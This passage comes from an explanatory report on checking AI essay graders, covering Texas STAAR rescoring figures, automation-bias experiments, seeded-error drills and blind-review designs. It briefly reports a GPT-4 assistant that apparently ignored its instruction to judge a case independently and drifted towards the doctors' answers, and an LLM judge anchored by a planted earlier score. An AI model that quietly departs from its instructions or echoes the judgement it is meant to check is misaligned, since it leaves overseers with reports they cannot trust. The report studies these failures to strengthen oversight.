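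The sample may have missed the fault because it occurred after people had finished their second readings, or because the 140 disagreements looked like ordinary ones. The teacher was better placed than a scorer in the sample because she knew her students and could see the marks beside the essays. Sighted review is usually the weaker check, but a mark that is wrong by several points is easy to spot beside the essay. Once the contractor knew about the problem, it rescored the affected essays across the state, which no single teacher could have done.

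### Rescoring on request

A Texas student whose mark came from the engine alone can get a human reading if her parents or school district asks for one. *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (News-Journal, 2025) reports that the state charges $50 per request and waives the fee if the mark changes. A rescore can raise a mark but not lower it, so the rescorer can correct only marks that are too low.

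Rescoring requests for Texas reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, according to Menchaca (2026), *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*. After the 2026 requests, the state raised more than 13,300 scores. The engine had given the original mark in 58% of those cases and a person in 42%.

The figures don't include how many of the 64,489 requests concerned engine marks. Without that number, the 58% doesn't show whether the engine makes more or fewer mistakes than people do, even when compared with the roughly 72% of responses it marks. The table shows what the same result would mean under three assumptions, if each request could lead to one raised score.

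| Share of requests first marked by the engine | Engine marks raised | Human marks raised |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 16% | 35% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 40% | 30% | 14% |

The engine looks more than twice as good as people in the top row but only half as good in the bottom row. Districts might have picked more engine-marked essays because they distrust computers, or they might have picked essays without regard to who marked them.

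The missing number wouldn't settle the question, because people mark the low-confidence responses, on which two readers often disagree. A fresh reader would therefore change more of the human marks even if people marked just as well as the engine. In a fair comparison, new readers would mark a random selection of ordinary responses that already have both an engine mark and a human mark, without seeing either. The comparison would count marks that should fall as well as those that should rise.

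The rate of score increases is also hard to interpret. About 21% of the 2026 requests led to a higher score, down from 28% in the summer of 2025, when the state was still working through that year's requests. We would expect a lower rate if districts sent their strongest cases first and a wider range later.

Ordinary disagreement could produce increases at about this rate. In the 2024 random sample, the engine and the human readers gave different marks for ideas on 46% of essays. If the human mark was higher in half of those cases, re-marking a random selection would raise about 23% of the marks, even if the engine was not harsh. A Texas court made a similar point when several districts sued over the engine. According to the News-Journal, Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote in July 2025 that rescoring can reveal whether the system and a human agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right.'"

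The 21% rate looks low. The state argues that districts send only tests with a reasonable chance of a higher mark, so the rate should be well above that of a random selection. It may be low because many requests concerned short answers, where marks differ less often, or because the rescorers could see the first mark and stayed close to it.

The agency's published rules don't specify whether rescorers see the engine's mark. Under those rules, the response goes to a human scorer, and ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, a guide from one of the state's regional education centers, adds that scorers "may adjust scores accordingly". That could describe either a blind re-mark or a review in which the scorer sees the engine's mark. The state says explicitly that routine scorers don't see the mark, and it could easily say the same of rescorers if it is true. If rescorers do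 see it, the examiner experiments suggest that the number of raised scores understates how often a reader who hadn't seen the mark would have disagreed with it.

In 2025, third-grade scores rose on rescoring more often than chance would explain. About 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted came back higher, according to the News-Journal. In Dallas, 85% of roughly 450 tests came back higher, and nearly 40% rose by 4 points or more out of 10.

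The marking rules may be part of the explanation, because they can make a small disagreement at the bottom of the scale look like a very large error. An essay that gets 0 for ideas automatically gets 0 for conventions, and the final score adds two readers' scores or doubles one expert's. If a rescorer gives a zero essay 1 point for ideas, it can also earn 1 or 2 points for conventions, and doubling the total gives 4 or 6 points out of 10.

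A zero also can't go down, so districts that submitted mainly zeros would see increases wherever the rescorer disagreed. Third grade had the largest share of automatic zeros in 2024, so the rules that assign them are worth checking, although the reported figures don't separate automatic zeros from other zeros. Without that check, a 70% success rate is too high to dismiss as normal variation in essay marking.

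### Who gets a second reading

State officials point out that the raised scores are a tiny part of the total. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports that more than 3.2 million students took the reading tests in spring 2026 and that under 0.5% of open-ended responses changed. That percentage is not an error rate, because it counts every response that nobody reread as correct and would have been zero if no district had requested rescoring.

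Whether a student gets a second reading depends partly on money. If the fee was still $50 in 2026, unsuccessful requests cost districts up to $2.6 million, or about $190 for each score that rose. Dallas decided the risk was worth taking. At Thomas Jefferson, one of its high schools, 22 of the 59 tests rescored in 2025 came back higher. Seven students went from failing their English test to passing, and some of them no longer had to take remedial classes. The principal told the newspaper that his students' parents, most of whom have low incomes, would be unlikely to risk $50 themselves.

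Having people read everything would remove that inequality. The state estimates that it would take four to five times as many human scorers and cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, or about $5 to $6 for each student who takes a reading test. It would also delay the results. Judging by the agreement figures, most students would probably get a mark no more reliable than the engine's. The benefit would go mainly to students whose work the engine misjudges with high confidence.

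Texas has added readings where a small error matters most. Since December 2025, the state has automatically rescored the essays of students whose totals are within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*, 2026). House Bill 8 requires such rescoring by hand from the 2027–28 school year, but according to the bulletin, the state decided to start early.

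This rule helps a student who is one point short of passing and whose parents would never have appealed. But a student whose essay the engine marked 4 points too low may be too far below the boundary to qualify. Students just above the boundary don't get a second reading, so errors in their scores remain. If automatic rescores, like requested ones, can only raise marks, the rule will also lift some students over the boundary by luck, and the share who reach each level will rise slightly even if nobody writes better.

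A separate review in 2026 helped twice as many students as the requests did. *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* (Menchaca, 2026) describes the state's annual check of "text entry" questions, where students type a number, a word or a phrase. Content experts reviewed more than 1.6 million exams and gave extra credit to about 27,200 students. The scoring engine had not marked any of these answers. The experts looked for errors across the whole test and corrected them for every student affected, so students didn't have to suspect one, find a district willing to appeal or risk a fee.

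## Procedures that keep the second judgement separate

Texas hides the engine's mark from its human scorers, but they read only about a quarter of the responses. A school with an AI grader also has to decide what the second reader sees and which essays she gets. It will usually need more than one procedure, because hiding the machine's mark from the reader doesn't remove errors that she and the machine both make.

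### A full blind read

A full blind read rules out anchoring, and in Ofqual's test two blind marks followed by discussion did best. But it requires a complete reading, and the teacher can't use anything useful the machine detected. The school should therefore combine the two marks instead of replacing one with the other.

Blinding can fail if the second reader gets indirect clues about the machine's judgement. Highlighting shows her which passages the machine flagged, and a teacher who knows she gets only disputed essays can tell that something is odd about each one.

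A school that wants a separate opinion from a language model should also send it the essay and criteria without the teacher's mark. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a trial in which 70 American doctors worked on written cases with an assistant built on GPT-4. Some doctors wrote their own answers first, then pasted them in with the case. The assistant had instructions to analyze the case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't.

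### A committed mark before the reveal

As a less demanding compromise, the teacher can record her own mark before seeing the machine's, then decide whether to revise it. This is meant to reduce anchoring and automation bias while still letting her use the machine's help.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two related designs. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button. Buçinca and colleagues call these three designs cognitive forcing functions, because they interrupt quick acceptance of the AI's suggestion.

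| Correct ingredient chosen | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong advice. The three designs didn't differ detectably, so the experiment supports slowing people down but doesn't show that deciding first is the best way to do it. People also tended to like and trust a design less if they did better with it when the advice was wrong. A school that asks its teachers which design they prefer may therefore end up with a weaker safeguard.

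Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of order in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They had 150 people judge criminal cases from witness statements, with a supposed AI system that was wrong about the last case. Everyone gave their own verdict and confirmed or modified the AI's, but half gave their own verdict first.

| Correct when the AI was wrong | Own verdict first | AI's verdict first |
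|---|---|---|
| Own verdict | 66% | 37% |
| Verdict after confirming or modifying the AI's | 43% | 34% |

The gap between the groups was large for people's own verdicts but not statistically significant for the AI-assisted ones. Of the 49 people who had judged the case correctly on their own, at least 17 abandoned the right answer after seeing the AI's verdict. Only 10 of the 74 people in their group adopted the AI's wrong verdict outright, but 32 settled on "medium" probability of guilt, much like a teacher who moves a mark from 8 to 6.5. A second experiment with 260 people found the same pattern. The benefit of judging first was therefore in the initial judgement, and a school will lose most of that benefit if it lets the revised mark overwrite the initial one.

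Results differ on how much people revise their first judgement after seeing the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists on X-rays of dogs. Those who decided first took no longer than those who saw the AI's flags from the start, and agreed with 65% of the flags rather than 71%. But they changed only 5% of the judgements on which they had disagreed with the AI, so they also ignored most of its good advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), by contrast, pathology experts who had already given a judgement moved about halfway to the AI's, and further under time pressure.

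Part of the explanation may be that a number has less influence once people have taken in the evidence. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment with 312 people who saw a number either before or after the information they needed for an estimate. If we assume their unaided estimates would have been right on average, the number had a weight of about 0.49 when it came first and still 0.32 when it came afterwards.

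The effect lasted longer in the experiment closest to teaching. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, recruited 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. Those who saw AI advice chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in 12 classroom scenarios, six of them with misleading advice. When the advice was misleading, judging before seeing it raised the odds of a correct final answer by a factor of 1.9 (95% interval 1.4 to 2.6). When the advice was good, the odds were 0.82 times as high (0.60 to 1.13), so judging first may have done no harm, or a fair amount. The task was choosing how to teach, which is different from marking.

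Delaying good advice probably reduces its benefit. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's answer first and 82% when they saw it second, which was not a significant difference. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw it first did 8.9% better. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so the doctors had a lot to gain from following it. The trial may also understate the benefit of AI advice given second, because the AI's answers in that group seem to have drifted towards the doctors'.

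Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in decisions about psychiatric violence risk. A teacher in a hurry can also type a 6 for every essay just to see the machine's mark. The software should lock her first mark, and the school should check whether her first marks vary as much as her final ones.

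### Seeding known marks and known errors

Someone who records a separate mark may still be a poor marker. Exam boards in England check for this by placing seeds, which are scripts that senior examiners have already marked, at random points in each examiner's work. The examiner doesn't know which scripts are seeds, and the board compares her marks on them with the agreed marks.

This tests how well someone marks blind. To find out whether a teacher corrects marks that she can see, a school would have to plant wrong ones. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose this for AI advice in general and compare it to the fake phishing emails that companies send their staff. They don't report a trial. For essays, it could work like this:

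1. Several teachers mark a set of essays blind and agree on a mark for each.
2. The school replaces the machine's mark on 50 of them with one that is 3 too high or 3 too low, and changes the machine's comments to match.
3. It mixes these into the reviewers' normal work, along with 50 essays on which the machine's mark is right.
4. It counts an error as corrected if the reviewer's mark is within 1 of the agreed mark.
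5. It removes the planted marks before any student sees them and tells the reviewers what happened.

Suppose the reviewers correct 30 of the 50 seeded errors. The estimated correction rate is 60%, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50), or about 7 percentage points. The 95% interval extends roughly 1.96 standard errors either side, from 46% to 74%. If the machine makes 80 errors of this kind in a year, the reviewers would miss about 32, but the true figure could be anywhere from 21 to 43. Halving the width of the interval would take 200 seeded errors.

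Fifty errors are enough to evaluate an arrangement, but not each teacher in it. If ten teachers get five errors each and all have a true correction rate of 60%, a given teacher has about a 9% chance of correcting at most one and an 8% chance of correcting all five. If some teachers really are more careful than others, the interval for the whole group should be somewhat wider.

The 60% can't be used to measure deference without a comparison. Hunter and colleagues count people as over-reliant only if they would have done better alone, so other teachers should mark the same 50 essays without seeing the machine's marks. If they come within 1 of the agreed mark on 45 essays, seeing the wrong mark lowers accuracy by about 30 percentage points. If they do so on only 32, the 60% mostly reflects how hard the essays are to mark. The 50 essays with correct machine marks help identify reviewers who change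 marks at random.

The school should also count harsh and lenient errors separately. If reviewers correct 20 of 25 harsh marks but only 10 of 25 lenient ones, the difference is 40 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15 to 65. That would be strong evidence that they are reluctant to lower marks.

All this requires 100 reviews that don't settle any student's mark, plus the blind readings. Planting marks that are wrong by 6 would exaggerate the correction rate, because such errors are easy to spot. It is better to plant real errors that the machine made in earlier years, because they occurred on essays that are difficult for it to grade. Hunter and colleagues also warn that staff may become anxious, overcorrect, or turn to AI tools that nobody monitors.

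Seeds can even reveal an error that teachers and the machine share, if the right answer doesn't come from teachers' marks. For example, a school could take a good essay and replace its reasons with fluent repetition of the same length. It would then know that the new version is worse, whatever mark it gets.

### Sending on the essays where models disagree

A school with limited time might have several models mark everything and send a human reader only the work on which the models' marks differ most. This is meant to focus her time on work the models have probably marked wrong, but it doesn't make her any more independent.

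Yeadon and colleagues tested this with five models. On physics questions from school exams and textbooks, most of them worth one or two marks, the 20% of answers with the widest spread accounted for 59% of the error in the models' average mark. If people marked those answers, the average error would fall from 12.7% of the available marks across all answers to 6.5% across the rest.

The method worked because these questions have a definite answer, so when two models disagree, at least one is wrong. It worked less well as marking depended more on judgement.

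| Type of work | Correlation between the models' disagreement and their error |
|---|---|
| Short physics questions | 0.85 |
| University exam questions | 0.40 |
| Graphs from coding tasks | 0.13 |
| Essays | −0.28 |

On the essays, choosing by disagreement did worse than choosing at random. That result comes from only 55 sets of essays, with an interval of about −0.51 to −0.02, and the human markers hardly agreed on how to rank them. It gives a school no reason to assume that the method works, though it doesn't prove that the method fails for every essay task.

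Even on the short questions, the method misses errors that the models share, because identical marks have no spread. The 13 wrong answers that got full marks from all five models would be last in the queue, along with nine answers that got full marks from people and zero from every model. One of the nine gave a difference in length as 9.361 yards, when the textbook answer was 9.4.

A faulty mark scheme can produce the same kind of agreement. When Yeadon and colleagues deliberately gave five models false solutions, every model gave a mark of zero to the same five multi-mark answers, which people had marked as fully correct. Adding more models wouldn't have helped, because they would have been given the same false solutions.

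The models also need to mark without seeing each other's scores. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), researchers attached a random low score, presented as a genuine earlier evaluation, to work that a model was about to judge. They concluded that such scores compromise the model's independence. If a second model sees the first model's score, their agreement may mean very little.

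A random sample can reveal grading errors that the models agree on, because every essay has the same chance of selection. It also shows whether the disputed essays contain more grading errors than the others. The school should choose this sample before it checks where the models disagree, then mix it with the disputed essays so that readers can't tell which group an essay came from.

### Comparing two essays without marks

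In pairwise comparison, which No More Marking uses on a large scale, judges only choose the better of two essays. They see no machine mark that could anchor their judgement. Because they don't assign marks themselves, it also doesn't matter if one judge is generous and another strict.

Each decision compares only two essays, so a reliable ranking takes many decisions. For each of 1,000 essays to appear in ten comparisons, judges would have to make 5,000 decisions. At 30 seconds each, that is about 42 hours of work. Judges who spent longer on the argument would need much more time. The result is only a ranking, so the school still needs some essays with agreed marks to turn it into grades.

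The AI's marks can still influence judges as they compare essays. If judges know that the software pairs essays with similar AI marks, they may treat obvious differences as close calls. If the final scale combines human and AI choices, as No More Marking's does, the school should also keep a scale that uses only the human choices.

A smaller set of comparisons can check for a particular bias. Suppose a school makes 100 pairs of essays that received the same mark from the machine, with one essay in each pair much longer than the other. If judges choose the shorter essay 65 times, with an interval of about 56 to 74, the machine probably gives too much credit for length by their standards. If they choose it about 50 times, the machine may be fair, or the judges may overrate length as much as it does. The school could distinguish between these explanations by using pairs in which it has padded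 one essay.

### Explanations, training and incentives

It is unclear whether reviewers catch more errors when an AI explains its marks. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who saw a wrong suggestion with an explanation did far worse than people with no AI. None of the reported groups saw a suggestion without an explanation, so the experiment doesn't show what effect the explanation had. *AI Watchdog* describes other results as mixed, though in one experiment presenting an assessment as a question improved people's judgement more than explaining it did. An AI grader could similarly show the teacher a question, such as "Does this paragraph support the claim?", and withhold its own answer. The question would still direct the teacher's attention, and the result may not carry over to essays.

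Training addresses a reader's competence and perhaps her awareness of automation bias. Research on medical diagnosis reviewed by Buçinca and colleagues suggests that teaching people about such biases works less well than interrupting them while they decide. Training everyone on the same sample essays can also increase the errors they have in common.

Rewards might help, depending on how they are designed. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that a new payment scheme reduced over-reliance on AI in an experiment with 180 people, but warns that badly designed incentives can make decisions worse.

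A school can use seeded errors to test any of these measures. For example, it could randomly assign half its reviewers to a training course, then compare the share of seeded errors that each half corrects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that share from 60% to 75%, it would need about 150 seeded errors in each half. A smaller test might miss a useful effect, and a survey of teachers' satisfaction with the course wouldn't measure that effect.

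### A design for 1,000 essays and 200 human reads

Suppose a school has 1,000 mock-exam essays, each marked out of 10, and its teachers have time for 200 readings. (In a real exam in England, Ofqual's rules would not allow the machine to be the only marker of the essays no teacher reads.) Three models mark every essay separately, and the school uses their average as the machine's mark. All the human readings are blind, so the school does not need to plant wrong machine marks.

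| Human reads | Essays | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Chosen at random from all 1,000 | Measure how far and how often the machine and teachers differ |
| 40 | Widest disagreement between models, among the other 900 | Find likely errors |
| 10 | Five essays in two versions, one padded and polished, with no better argument | Look for errors that teachers and the machine share |
| 30 | Second readings by a different teacher | Settle large differences |
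| 20 | Essays whose writers ask for a reading | Find errors that the school's own choices missed |

The school shuffles the first 150 essays together and removes the names. Different teachers read the two versions of each altered essay, so that nobody recognizes it. Each teacher locks her mark before anyone compares it with the machine's. If the two marks are less than 2 apart, the student gets their average. Otherwise, another teacher reads the essay blind, and the student gets the average of the two human marks.

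Suppose 12 of the 100 random essays have a gap of 2 or more. That suggests about 120 such essays in the whole set, with an interval of roughly 70 to 200. If 12 of the 40 disputed essays also have a gap that large, their rate is 30%, compared with 12% in the random sample, so choosing essays by disagreement was probably worthwhile. If the two rates are similar, the school should add those 40 readings to the random sample next time.

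The 24 essays with large gaps each get one of the 30 second readings. The other six readings go to essays on which the teacher and the machine agreed, so that the second teacher can't assume that every essay she gets is in dispute.

The random sample also helps students whose essays nobody read. If the machine's marks average 0.4 below the teachers', and the gaps have a standard deviation of 1.25, the interval for the average gap is about 0.2 to 0.6. The school can raise all the machine's marks by 0.4 before it calculates any averages. It should then look at groups of essays separately. If 30 of the 100 are long and the machine marks those 1.5 too low on average, the interval is about 1.1 to 1.9, and the school has good reason to correct the marks of all the long essays or to find time for people to read them.

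The altered essays are a cruder check. If teachers and the machine both give the padded versions higher marks, neither can be trusted to catch the other's mistakes on such essays. Five pairs are only enough to detect a strong preference, so the school should keep them and add more each year.

Using all 200 readings for sighted review would cover 200 of the students' essays, while the blind design covers 140 before any requests. But if sighted reviewers gave the machine's mark a weight of 0.5, they would record a gap of 2 marks only where they would have differed by 4 when reading blind. The blind design finds more of the smaller disagreements, though it still leaves about 95 essays with a gap of 2 or more among the 860 that no teacher has read. Correcting the machine's general harshness will remove some of those gaps. For the others, the student's best chance is one of the 20 readings on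 request, which should be free and blind like the rest.
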